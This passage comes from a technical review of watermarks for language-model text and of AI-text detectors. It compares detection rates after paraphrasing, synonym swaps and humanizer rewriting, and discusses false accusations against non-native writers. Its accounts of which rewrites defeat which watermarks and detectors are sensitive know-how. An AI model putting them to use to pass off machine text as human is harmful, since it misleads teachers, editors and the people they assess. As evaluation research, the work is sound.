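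Paraphrasing isn't covered, because a paraphraser adds and reorders words and chooses its changes according to meaning, not at random. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) comes closer by allowing any mix of substitutions, insertions and deletions up to a fixed share of the text's length, although some of its results assume a very large vocabulary. The spun version of the bridge passage differs from the original by six edits, or 23 percent of its 26 words. The paraphrase takes at least 17 edits, or 65 percent, partly because moving "March" forward counts as several edits. A guarantee for 25 percent would cover the spun passage but not the paraphrase. The Unigram-Watermark's guarantee has the same limitation because it also depends on the number of edits.

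### Watermarks in the weights of open models

Most watermarks are part of the software that picks the words, so anyone who runs an open model can leave them out. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues put the mark in the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They add a small random amount to the bias of each token in the last layer, which makes the model slightly more or less likely to write that token in any context. The detector uses these amounts as its key and adds them up for all the different tokens in a text. The method resembles a fixed green list, except that the amount varies from token to token.

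An attacker who has the marked model but not the original doesn't know which way to move each bias. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guesses mostly miss the right direction, so by the theorem the attacker has to change the biases roughly 60 times as much as the watermark did, ignoring constant factors. Changes that large should also ruin the model's writing.

The theorem measures quality by how far the biases are from their original values, which doesn't directly measure what readers would think of the text. It also assumes that the attacker's best guess for the original model is the marked one, with normally distributed uncertainty around it. An attacker with an unmarked earlier release of the same model would know more. When the detector has only text, the proof covers attackers who change the last layer's biases and nothing else. Christ and colleagues argue that other changes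 wouldn't help much, but leave the proof to future work.

The text must also contain enough different tokens and enough entropy. If the added amounts have a standard deviation of 0.3, the proof guarantees only that the detector misses no more than 44 percent of texts with 100 different tokens. Most texts in the experiments had fewer than 100.

The experiments used two OPT models and texts of about 300 tokens. When the standard deviation was at least 0.5, the detector caught at least 80 percent of the texts from the unaltered marked model. Unmarked text had a quality score of about 60 out of 100. In the strongest attack on the weights, the score had dropped to 0 by the time detection fell to 50 percent.

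However, the guarantee covers changes to the model, not to the text it writes, so it doesn't apply when someone paraphrases the output with another model, which requires no change to the weights. The only text edits the team tested were random token substitutions, and the watermark withstood a moderate number of them.

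## Watermarks placed in meaning instead of words

Paraphrasing weakens a token watermark because the signal survives only in wording that the rewriter copies. A faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning, so from late 2023 researchers tried putting the signal in the meaning instead, much as DSpin had compared the words that a spinner couldn't change. In the researchers' own tests, these semantic watermarks withstand rewording better than an ordinary green list. They do much worse when the rewriter reorganizes the sentences, and they work poorly when a text has only one acceptable meaning.

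### How SemStamp chooses sentences

The best-known design comes from Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SemStamp*. It works on whole sentences and takes four steps for each one:

1. An encoder, which is a small language model, converts the previous sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
2. Three secret planes cut the space of vectors into eight regions. The software finds the region that holds the previous sentence.
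3. That region and the key determine which two of the eight regions are allowed for the next sentence.
4. The language model drafts a sentence. The software keeps it if its vector lands in an allowed region and isn't too close to a plane. Otherwise the model drafts another, up to a maximum number of tries.

The detector repeats the first three steps and counts the sentences that fall in allowed regions. About a quarter of the sentences in an unmarked text do so by chance. The detector then computes the same *z* as for the green list, using sentences instead of tokens, so 10 matches out of 10 give a *z* of about 5.5.

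Suppose the model has just written that the council closed the old bridge, and its draft of the next sentence, about the northern road, lands in a blocked region. A rewording of that draft would probably land there too, so the model has to write about something else, such as the cost of the repairs. A later paraphrase of the passage will still include a sentence about the cost. Unlike a token watermark, which mostly affects wording, SemStamp affects what the text says.

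Rewording moves the vector a little. If the angle between a sentence and its paraphrase is θ degrees, both fall in the same region with probability (1 − θ/180)³. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 means the same direction, the angle is about 26 degrees and the probability is about 63 percent. A match also depends on the previous sentence staying in its region, so only about 39 percent of matches would survive, apart from new ones that arise by chance. A green list with a context width of one has the same weakness, because each match also depends on the previous token.

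Hou and colleagues raised these odds by training the encoder on news paragraphs and their paraphrases, so that it gives a paragraph and its paraphrase more similar vectors. They also rejected drafts whose vectors were close to a plane, where a small shift would move them into another region.

### Detection after sentence-by-sentence paraphrasing

Hou and colleagues tested 200-token texts from a version of the small model OPT-1.3B at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The ranges below cover news, book summaries and Reddit posts. Pegasus and Parrot are small models that rewrite one sentence at a time. For the last row, GPT-3.5 wrote 10 paraphrases of each sentence, and the researchers favored the one that shared the fewest pairs of neighboring words with the original.

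| Rewriting | Green list detected | SemStamp detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5–99.4% | 93.9–98.8% |
| Pegasus | 82.1–89.7% | 83.7–92.8% |
| Parrot | 22.8–42.0% | 56.2–70.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.2–27.3% | 33.9–55.0% |
| GPT-3.5, fewest shared word pairs | 4.4–19.3% | 31.3–47.4% |

SemStamp's advantage is largest in the last row, as one would expect if its signal doesn't depend on copied word pairs. But even ordinary paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 hid the watermark in roughly half to two-thirds of the texts.

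The marked texts were almost as fluent as unmarked ones, with a perplexity of 10.20 compared with 10.02. Perplexity doesn't measure whether the watermark changed the content, because a sentence about repair costs can be as fluent as one about a detour.

### Splitting, merging and reordering

GPT-3.5 paraphrased each sentence separately in that test, so the sentences mostly kept their order and boundaries. Someone who pastes a whole page into a chatbot gets a freer rewrite. In *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 paraphrased 500 whole texts, and most of the results had a different number of sentences.

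SemStamp checks each sentence against the one before it, so a 12-sentence text has 11 links to check. Splitting sentence 5 usually breaks its links to sentences 4 and 6. Merging sentences 5 and 6, or swapping them, breaks three links. Three separate merges can break nine of the 11, even if every fact remains, and the new links match only by chance.

When GPT-3.5 rewrote book summaries as whole texts, SemStamp's detection rate fell from 91.4 to 17.0 percent at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased the same type of text sentence by sentence in the other study, the detection rate was 55.0 percent. The two studies differ in other ways, including the instructions to GPT-3.5, so restructuring may not explain the whole gap. But Li and colleagues also deleted a random fifth of the sentences without rewording the rest, and this alone cut detection to around 50 percent at a false-positive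 rate of 5 percent.

### AliMark's fixed sequence

AliMark removes the dependence on the previous sentence. Its key includes a long secret sequence of bits, split into blocks of eight. The first sentence of a text should match the first block, the second sentence the second block, and so on. To get a sentence's bits, the software compares its vector with eight secret directions and records a 1 for each direction the vector points toward and a 0 for each it points away from. The model drafts 64 candidates for each sentence, and the software picks one with the most matching bits. If the bits were independent coin flips, the best draft would match all eight about 22 percent of the time and at least seven about 90 percent of the time.

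The detector then tries to undo any merging or splitting of sentences by the paraphraser. For a 12-sentence text, it tests the original, the 11 versions with two neighboring sentences merged and the 12 versions with one sentence cut in half. It aligns each version with the secret sequence, allowing for missing and extra blocks, much as a spelling checker matches a misspelled word to the right one. The best alignment gives the score. If the paraphraser splits a sentence, the later sentences therefore shift by one place but still count as evidence of the watermark.

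The table gives detection rates for 12-sentence texts from OPT-1.3B at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. PMark is another recent sentence-level watermark. DIPPER changed about 60 percent of the words without reordering.

| Watermark and type of text | Unedited | Pegasus | DIPPER | GPT-3.5, whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemStamp, book summaries | 91.4% | 65.8% | 20.3% | 17.0% |
| PMark, book summaries | 97.0% | 82.6% | 26.6% | 29.2% |
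| AliMark, book summaries | 100.0% | 93.8% | 55.8% | 60.2% |
| SemStamp, web text | 84.2% | 47.1% | 14.7% | 12.7% |
| PMark, web text | 94.8% | 78.6% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| AliMark, web text | 99.2% | 69.6% | 37.0% | 36.0% |

AliMark clearly improves on SemStamp, but it still missed 40 to 64 percent of the texts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. Its lead over PMark was smaller with another model, the small Qwen3-1.7B. When GPT-3.5 rewrote that model's web text, AliMark detected 29.2 percent of the texts and PMark detected 25.2 percent.

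The paper's comparison with token watermarks is less reliable. It reports that detection of the green-list watermark on book summaries fell to 1.0 percent after paraphrasing with Pegasus, while Hou and colleagues had measured 89.7 percent with the same paraphraser and type of text. SemStamp's detection rate after Pegasus was also lower than in the original study. The two teams may have used different watermark strengths or software, but with a gap that wide, it is hard to tell how much better AliMark is than older methods.

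Because the sequence is fixed, every marked text starts from the first block, and the opening sentences all lean toward the same part of the vector space. Li and colleagues measured the perplexity of individual texts, which wouldn't reveal this pattern. The published detector also compares a 12-sentence text with at most the first 20 blocks. If someone copies sentences 50 to 61 from a long document, their blocks lie outside that range and the detector will probably miss them. It could search the whole sequence, but the extra comparisons would produce more chance matches, so it would need a higher threshold.

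Other recent designs also avoid the chain of sentences. *SemField* (Gumma, Majumdar and Poria, 2026) adds up the vectors of all the sentences and steers the total in a secret direction. Reordering the sentences doesn't change the total, and the paper also derives limits on the damage from inserting or deleting sentences. *PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) ties the random draw of tokens to clusters of meaning and reports better detection than token watermarks at several strengths of paraphrasing. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) combines the meaning of the context with that of individual tokens. It reports its best results against translation, with less computation than other semantic watermarks.

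### PostMark's inserted words

SemStamp and AliMark need control over what the model writes. *PostMark* (Chang, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) marks a finished text instead, so a third party could watermark the output of a model it doesn't run.

PostMark uses a secret table that pairs each of 3,266 common words with the vector of an unrelated document. The software computes a vector for the whole passage and finds the words whose paired vectors are closest to it. After dropping words that would fit poorly, it has GPT-4o rewrite the passage to include the rest. By default, the list is 12 percent as long as the passage, or about 27 words for a passage of 225. The detector computes the passage's vector again, looks up the list and counts how many of its words, or close synonyms, appear in the text. This works after a paraphrase if the vector has barely changed and the inserted words are still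 there.

At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, PostMark detected 99.4 percent of unedited GPT-4 texts on encyclopedia topics, and 59.4 percent after GPT-3.5 paraphrased them sentence by sentence. Across five models and three kinds of text, detection after paraphrasing ranged from 46.4 to 72.5 percent.

A fixed green list did better than PostMark on text from the base version of Llama-3-8B, with 79.6 to 93.4 percent detected after paraphrasing. On two chat models, whose word choices had less than half the entropy, the green list's detection rate was only 31.8 to 56.0 percent, compared with 46.4 to 69.2 percent for PostMark. Low entropy affects PostMark less because GPT-4o adds the words after the text is generated.

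Chang and colleagues also compared methods on news text from OPT-1.3B. After paraphrasing, the detection rate was 77.2 percent for the fixed list, 67.2 percent for PostMark and 33.9 percent for SemStamp, so placing the signal in the meaning doesn't guarantee better detection than a robust token watermark. But the fixed list is easier to reverse-engineer, and the strong setting in this test made some texts repetitive. On Llama-3-8B text, GPT-4 Turbo rated the version marked with the fixed list at least as good as the unmarked one in only 17 percent of pairs, compared with 74 percent for PostMark.

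PostMark lengthened GPT-4's texts from 301 to 507 tokens on average, and some of the additions were new claims, such as praise for a military officer's attention to detail. Inserting fewer words does less harm but weakens the watermark. When the list of words to insert grew from 6 to 30 percent of the text's length, detection after paraphrasing rose from 20.8 to 98 percent, but the share of pairs in which the judge rated the marked text at least as good fell from 84 to 55 percent. Watermarking costs about 1.2 cents per 100 tokens, based on the paper's total of $18.50 for 500 texts of about 300 tokens. The paper gives a figure of about $1.20 per 100 tokens, which doesn't match that total.

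### Two paraphrasers that write zeros and ones

Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers*, also start from a finished text, which a person may have written. They trained two small paraphrasers, with 1.1 billion parameters each, and a classifier to tell their sentences apart. They rewarded the paraphrasers for being easy to distinguish and for keeping the original meaning. To hide a message, the first paraphraser rewrites a sentence for each 0 and the second for each 1. The classifier then recovers the bits.

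A 128-token text carried between five and six bits on average, and the classifier read 95.6 percent of them correctly. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the method detected 98.0 percent of unedited texts. Detection fell to 67.4 percent after translation into Spanish and back, 53.7 percent after paraphrasing with Pegasus, and 43.9 percent after paraphrasing with Llama-2-7B.

Xu and colleagues explain that this loss is hard to avoid because the watermarking step keeps the meaning of the text. Although the watermark covers whole sentences, its signal has to lie in their wording and style, and another paraphrase can change both. In the extreme case, a second rewriter could happen to restore the original unmarked text.

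The team also trained a version of the classifier on altered texts. On texts that Llama-2-7B had paraphrased, this version had a higher AUC (0.924, up from 0.865) but detected fewer watermarked texts at a 1 percent false-positive rate (36.8 percent, down from 43.9 percent). Someone who looked only at the AUC would miss this drop and conclude that the watermark had become more robust.

### Translations and summaries

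SemStamp relies on the model being able to vary what a sentence means, and translation leaves little room for that. All good translations of a sentence mean nearly the same thing, so they tend to fall in the same region, a problem that Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026) call region collapse in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*. If the key blocks that region, the model has to choose a bad translation or write an unmarked one.

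They sampled 100 likely outputs for each task. In SemStamp's vector space, the translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for open-ended texts. By the earlier formula, two translations that similar fall in the same region about 78 percent of the time, compared with about 34 percent for two open-ended texts. When a model translated paragraphs of eight to ten sentences, SemStamp detected only 30.0 percent of the unparaphrased translations at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. It had detected 90.9 percent of open-ended texts from another model.

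SeqMark first samples 50 likely outputs and averages their vectors. It then subtracts this average from each candidate's vector, which removes what the candidates have in common and spreads them across the regions. SeqMark detected all the marked paragraph translations in the test, with about the same translation quality.

However, the detector has to reproduce the same 50 samples to find the regions, so it needs the language model and the prompt, including the source text. A teacher or editor who finds a suspicious paragraph may not have these. A faster version predicts the average from the prompt without running the language model, but it was less accurate.

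SeqMark also loses much of the advantage of placing a watermark in meaning instead of words. Its regions have to separate different translations of the same sentence, and a paraphrase of a translation is another translation. Le and colleagues acknowledge that a strong paraphraser might therefore move a sentence into a blocked region.

### Drafts, short texts and encoders

Redrawing sentences takes a lot of computation. With two of eight regions allowed, SemStamp should need about four drafts per sentence, but the rule against drafts near a plane raised the average to 13.8. Generation took 20.9 times as long as it did without a watermark, or 5.26 times as long if that rule was dropped. Writing the drafts in parallel shortens the wait but takes more memory and saves little computation. AliMark's 64 drafts are also hard to reduce. Using only eight lowered detection of book summaries rewritten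 by GPT-3.5 from 66.6 to 29.6 percent, at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. A chatbot would also have to hold back each sentence until the software had checked it, while a token watermark lets words appear as the model writes them.

Some later designs try to reject fewer drafts. *k-SemStamp* (2024) replaces the random planes with clusters fitted to a particular kind of text, so more drafts land well inside a region. *Beyond Semantic Narrowing* (2026) argues that allowed regions placed at random often exclude the most natural next sentences, so it centers the allowed region on the previous sentence.

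Short texts are harder for these watermarks, because a text with 200 tokens to check may have only 10 sentences. Suppose a quarter of the regions are allowed and each sentence still has a 70 percent chance of matching after a paraphrase. To keep false positives under 1 percent in four-sentence texts, the detector has to require four matches, since requiring three would flag about 5 percent of unmarked texts. It then catches 24 percent of the paraphrased texts. With 12 sentences, it needs only eight matches and catches about 72 percent. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on book summaries rewritten by GPT-3.5, where AliMark detected 29.2 percent of four-sentence texts and 66.6 percent of 12-sentence texts at a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

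The results also depend on what the encoder treats as similar. Replacing AliMark's encoder lowered that 66.6 percent to 55.2 percent with one alternative and 56.8 percent with another. *k-SemStamp* reports weaker detection after paraphrasing when the encoder was trained on a different kind of text. If the encoder treats a sentence and its negation as similar, the watermark might survive an edit that reverses a fact, and the detector would link the provider to a claim its model never generated.

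### How strong the test paraphrasers were

None of these designs was tested against a paraphraser close to the best models of late 2026. Pegasus and Parrot date from 2020 and 2021, GPT-3.5 from 2022, and DIPPER and Llama-2-7B from 2023. The tests of SemStamp, AliMark, PostMark and the paired paraphrasers also used only one round of paraphrasing per text.

A better paraphraser could leave more or less of a SemStamp or AliMark watermark intact. Older paraphrasers often changed the meaning by mistake, which moves a sentence's vector. In an example from the SemStamp paper, Pegasus turned "joined Thames Valley Police less than a month ago" into a statement that the man "was the chief inspector", and split the sentence in two. A current model that rewords each sentence faithfully might leave more of the watermark. But it can also reorganize a whole page while keeping the facts. AliMark's detector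 tries only one merge or split at a time, so its results of 36.0 and 60.2 percent after GPT-3.5 paraphrasing are not safe estimates for heavy rewriting today.

The outlook is worse for the other two designs that mark finished text. PostMark's signal is in added words, and a current model can shorten a padded passage without losing its main points. Chang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase sentence by sentence, partly because it tended to drop important content from whole texts. Their test therefore left out the kind of rewrite most likely to remove the added words. The paired paraphrasers' signal is a difference in style between two very small models. Paraphrasing with Llama-2-7B hid it in more than half of the texts, and a stronger model would probably preserve even less of it.

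SeqMark has no published detection rate after paraphrasing. Le and colleagues measured only translation quality, which fell from 85.0 to 80.1 on an automatic scale, and argued that current paraphrasers damage translations too much to be a serious threat. That may have been true of the paraphraser they used, but today's models can reword a translated sentence without losing that much quality.

The impossibility theorem of Zhang, Edelman and colleagues also covers semantic watermarks, because it doesn't require the attacker to keep the original meaning.

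## Detectors without a watermark: rewritten text and false accusations

A teacher or editor without the watermark key can still run a text through a post-hoc detector. Rewriting affects these detectors differently from watermarks. Swapping synonyms can reduce their accuracy more than paraphrasing does, and some detectors identify rewritten text more easily than the original. In published tests, the best commercial detectors of 2025 and 2026 catch most rewritten text. It is less certain that they avoid flagging honest writers' work as AI-written, because the tests cover some kinds of writers much better than others.

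### Detectors that measure predictability

Language models mostly write words to which other language models give a high probability, and people do so less. The usual measure is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the average (geometric mean) probability that a model gives each token. If every token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. Replacing one token with a rare synonym that has a probability of 0.001 raises it to about 7, even if the other tokens' probabilities don't change. A second swap like this raises it to about 12.

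For comparison, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, measured average perplexities of 3.4 for ChatGPT, 5.0 for GPT-4 and 9.1 for human text. Two rare words in ten can therefore raise the perplexity of a machine-written sentence above the human average. Substituting more common words lowers perplexity and can make a person's writing look machine-written.

Perplexity alone is a crude test because some people write predictably. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared each passage with altered versions of itself instead. Their method has three steps:

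1. T5 replaces random two-word stretches, about 15 percent of the passage, and repeats this to make 100 versions.
2. The model suspected of writing the passage computes the log probability of the original and of every version.
3. The detector subtracts the versions' average from the original's value and flags the passage if the difference is large.

A model tends to pick likely words, so almost any change to its text lowers the text's probability, while changes to a person's text can raise or lower it. On fake news articles by GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method that needed no training.

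A spinner's synonyms make the passage less likely before DetectGPT tests it. Some of T5's replacements may then restore a more likely word, which shrinks the difference in likelihood that DetectGPT measures. A paraphraser replaces most of the first model's choices with its own, which is probably why DIPPER lowered DetectGPT's accuracy so much in the 2023 experiments.

DetectGPT is also slow, because it scores many versions of the text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids the repeated scoring by looking at the probability of each token separately. Binoculars, a similar detector, uses two related language models. It divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how improbable one model's predictions are under the other, which adjusts for passages where almost any next word would be improbable.

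### Detectors trained on examples

A trained detector learns from a large collection of texts labeled as human or AI. Developers don't choose the features it uses, which may include favorite words, sentence rhythms or the way paragraphs end. Pangram, a commercial detector, works this way and doesn't use perplexity, according to the research group Epoch AI. Sources describe GPTZero differently. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) calls it a classifier, while Epoch AI reports that it relies on perplexity and on how much perplexity varies across a text.

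A synonym swap lowers a trained detector's score if it removes a word that the detector associates with AI. Rarer words can also lower the score if the human-written training examples had a more varied vocabulary. But synonym programs and paraphrasers leave patterns of their own, and rewriting can make a text easier to detect if the training texts contained similar patterns. The classifiers for spun articles, for example, were nearly perfect on a spinner they had trained on but weak on a new one.

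### The RAID benchmark

Dugan and colleagues built RAID because developers were testing detectors on their own collections, often without reporting a false-positive rate. They took about 15,000 human documents of eight kinds, including news, recipes and poetry, and had 11 language models write a counterpart to each. They then expanded the collection to more than 6 million texts by varying the generation settings and applying 11 kinds of alteration. These included paraphrasing with DIPPER and swapping in synonyms suggested by BERT. The team set the threshold of each of 12 detectors to flag 5 percent of the human documents.

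| Detector | Method | Unedited | Synonym swaps | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | predictability | 62.6% | 31.2% | 47.2% |
| Binoculars | predictability | 79.6% | 43.5% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa-Large | trained on GPT-2 text | 56.7% | 79.4% | 72.9% |
| RADAR | trained on altered text | 70.9% | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| GPTZero | commercial | 66.5% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Originality | commercial | 85.0% | 96.5% | 96.7% |

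Synonym swaps lowered the two predictability detectors' scores by 31 and 36 percentage points, but paraphrasing did not lower Binoculars' score. This is probably because DIPPER is itself a language model, so its paraphrases are predictable text. Token watermarks show the opposite pattern. In the earlier comparison of ten watermarks, DIPPER lowered SynthID-Text's score far more than synonym swaps did.

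The RoBERTa detector and Originality did better on rewritten text than on the originals. Dugan and colleagues point out that GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5 and BERT date from the same period and were trained on similar data. Rewriting with T5 or BERT may have made newer models' text more like the GPT-2 text that the RoBERTa detector was trained to detect. Originality's training data is secret, so its improvement is harder to explain.

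The rates for unedited text are low partly because RAID includes unusual settings. One of them, which discourages a model from repeating words, cut accuracy by up to 38 points. GPTZero detected 97.1 percent of GPT-4's texts but only 24.8 percent of those from the base version of MPT, an open model. The allowed false-positive rate is also lenient, at one wrong flag for every 20 human-written texts. ZeroGPT couldn't get its rate even that low, and flagged at least 16.9 percent of human documents at any usable threshold. Dugan and colleagues opposed any use of detectors to punish people.

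### Readers who know AI writing

People with the right experience can detect AI-written text better than most software. Russell and colleagues hired five native English speakers who often used AI for writing or editing, and gave them 300 nonfiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model had written the other half to match their headlines. The readers received no training or feedback. They read the articles in five batches of 60. In one batch, GPT-4o's articles had been paraphrased by software. For another, the team gave OpenAI's o1-pro a list of the clues the readers used to spot AI writing and told it to avoid them.

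| Share of AI articles detected | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, avoiding the clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five readers | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Pangram, trained on humanized text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 76.7% | 46.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 56.7% | 86.7% | 23.3% |
| Binoculars, standard threshold | 100% | 60.0% | 73.3% | 6.7% |

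The readers' majority vote missed one in 150 AI articles and flagged no human ones. Paraphrasing seems to have given them more clues. When they correctly identified AI text, they mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88 percent of their explanations for paraphrased articles, compared with 69.8 percent for GPT-4o's unparaphrased ones. A paraphraser that is itself a language model can add patterns that readers recognize as AI writing.

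Each batch had only 30 AI articles, so a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate of about 90 percent. The readers also differed widely, which the combined vote doesn't show. One of them missed every AI article in the last batch, fooled by contractions and slang. Four other people, who rarely used AI or never wrote with it, did no better than chance but were confident. Five readers at $2 each cost $10 per article, which may be reasonable for a misconduct hearing but not for a forum with thousands of posts a day.

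Binoculars' score fell from 100 to 60 percent on the paraphrased articles, although paraphrasing with DIPPER had not lowered it in RAID. A detector's result on text from one paraphraser is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on text from another.

### Commercial detectors in 2025 and 2026

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, by the economists Jabarian and Imas (2025), is the most detailed independent audit. It used 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including novels, news, reviews and résumés. Four models, among them GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, wrote matching passages. The economists then ran every AI passage through StealthGPT, a commercial "humanizer" that rewrites AI text to avoid detection. The ranges below cover the six genres and, for the AI text, all four models.

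| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed | Missed after StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2.0% | 0–5.0% |
| Originality | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 2.3–20.7% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7.0% | 25.5–77.3% |

The first two columns make all three detectors look better than they are, because the audit chose a separate threshold for each genre using the same passages it then scored. For restaurant reviews, Pangram's threshold was 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, though its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.15 percent. It missed between 1.3 and 2.7 percent of the unaltered AI passages, depending on which model wrote them.

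StealthGPT also changed what some texts said. In one of the audit's examples, it rewrote a story about a bill that had failed in the North Dakota Senate and attributed the outcome to "a recent court loss". Such a rewrite would be useless to anyone who needs accurate facts, so some of the missed passages may not count as successful rewrites.

Pangram reports even better figures for its newer version. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), which Russell also co-wrote, gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041 percent and a miss rate of 0.34 percent. According to eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, the false-positive rate comes from a million samples of English web text, which means about 41 were wrongly flagged. The company also says that Pangram 4 catches 98.83 percent of AI text from 13 humanizers, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes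 only one mistake*.

The technical report also gives an AUC of 0.9916, but a detector with those two error rates would have an AUC of at least 0.996 on the same texts. The AUC and the error rates must come from different texts or different scores, so it would be a mistake to combine them.

Outside evidence supports the low false-positive rate for web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from a control period. Pangram 4 flagged two of them, while an open detector flagged 1,593. But Pangram 4 detected only 70.8 percent of the machine-written texts in a non-English test set.

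AI-written text can also avoid detection without being rewritten. Epoch AI gave three current models five passages by a known author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality missed 10, 11 and 18 percent of these imitations, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. When Epoch AI only asked for a text on the same topic, the detectors missed 1 percent or less. The test didn't include Pangram 4 or any paraphrasing.

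### What it costs to catch more

Rewriting pushes the scores of AI texts down toward those of human texts. A lower threshold recovers some of the lost detections, but it also flags more people. Jabarian and Imas measured the trade-off by fixing the highest acceptable false-positive rate and counting the misses. These are their results for unaltered text from Claude Opus 4:

| Highest false-positive rate allowed | Missed by Pangram | Missed by Originality | Missed by GPTZero |
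|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 23.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 0% | 2.9% |

Originality misses 23 percent of AI texts when it wrongly flags about 5 in 1,000 human texts. Reducing the misses to under 1 percent raises the wrong flags to about 50 in 1,000. GPTZero allows almost no such trade-off. It gave 0.7 percent of the human passages scores as high as those of AI text, so if at most 0.5 percent of human passages may be wrongly flagged, no threshold lets it flag anything.

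The trade-off can be much worse on paraphrased text. At its standard threshold, Binoculars caught 18 of the 30 paraphrased articles in the test by Russell and colleagues and flagged two of the 30 human ones. At its stricter threshold, it flagged no human articles but caught only four of the paraphrased ones. Pangram has said that some of its internal models detect humanized text almost perfectly, but that it doesn't release them because they flag more human writing.

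An average false-positive rate also doesn't show which writers are flagged most often. In Epoch AI's test, Originality wrongly flagged 19 of 495 human passages as AI-written, or 4 percent. Sixteen of the 19 were fiction. The rate was 10 percent for fiction and about 1 percent for blogs and scientific writing. How many accusations are false also depends on how many people in the group used AI.

### Essays by non-native English writers

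The best-known case of uneven errors involves people writing in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2 percent of the TOEFL essays as AI-written and 5.2 percent of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had lower perplexity than the rest.

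The researchers then had ChatGPT change the word choices. When it gave the TOEFL essays a richer vocabulary, the false-positive rate fell to 11.8 percent. When it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, their rate rose to 56.7 percent. In another test, detectors flagged up to 100 percent of the college application essays ChatGPT had written, but at most 13 percent after it rewrote them in more literary language.

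Critics point out that the samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, as Liang and colleagues acknowledged. The two groups also differed in age and assignment as well as in native language. *Style as a Confound* (2026) notes that differences in subject, academic field and personal habits could raise a group's scores, and proposes comparing texts before and after language editing so that author and content stay the same. The vocabulary experiment already addresses part of this objection, because changing the wording of the same essays moved the error rates in both directions.

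Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, replied that it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), which reports this reply, adds that autistic writers may face a similar problem, but cites only anecdotal evidence for this.

The pattern may not hold in other languages. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than those by native speakers. A detector that relies on predictability would therefore be more likely to flag the native speakers. One possible reason for the difference is that Czech has many word endings, and language models assign a low probability to wrong ones.

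The newer tests don't show whether the best commercial detectors still wrongly flag second-language English writers more often. Epoch AI used text by well-known authors, and Jabarian and Imas sorted their passages by genre without reporting the writers' first language. A false-positive rate near zero for novels and news articles is good evidence that detectors no longer make the gross errors of 2023 on ordinary prose, but it is much weaker evidence about their accuracy on the writing of a student with two years of English.

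### Training on rewritten text

Developers can train a detector to catch rewritten AI text by adding such text to its training data. *DAMAGE* (2025), a paper from Pangram's researchers, examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasers for this purpose. In a test by Pangram, this training raised detection of humanized text from 73.1 to 93.7 percent, while detection of unaltered AI text stayed at 100 percent. GPTZero detected 34.5 percent of the humanized texts, and Binoculars detected 29.7 percent. These figures come from a vendor, but the audit with StealthGPT found a similar gap between Pangram and GPTZero.

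It is less clear how well such a detector works on rewriters it has not seen. StealthGPT and the 13 humanizers in the Pangram 4 test were already on the market, so Pangram could have trained on them. *DAMAGE* addresses this by training a new rewriting model to fool the detector, and reports that the detector remained effective. The only outside evidence comes from the batch in which o1-pro avoided the readers' clues, a method that Russell and colleagues had just invented. The version of Pangram with humanizer training caught 29 of the 30 articles and wrongly flagged three human ones, while the version without it caught 27 and wrongly flagged two. Both did far better than GPTZero, which caught 14, but with samples this small the difference between the two Pangram versions could be due to chance.

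RADAR shows that training against paraphrasers doesn't help much if the detector no longer recognizes text from the models people use. Its developers trained it on text altered to fool it, and in RAID it lost less than 4 percentage points to either kind of rewriting. But in the later study it detected only 3 of the 30 paraphrased GPT-4o articles and none of the articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though nobody had rewritten them.

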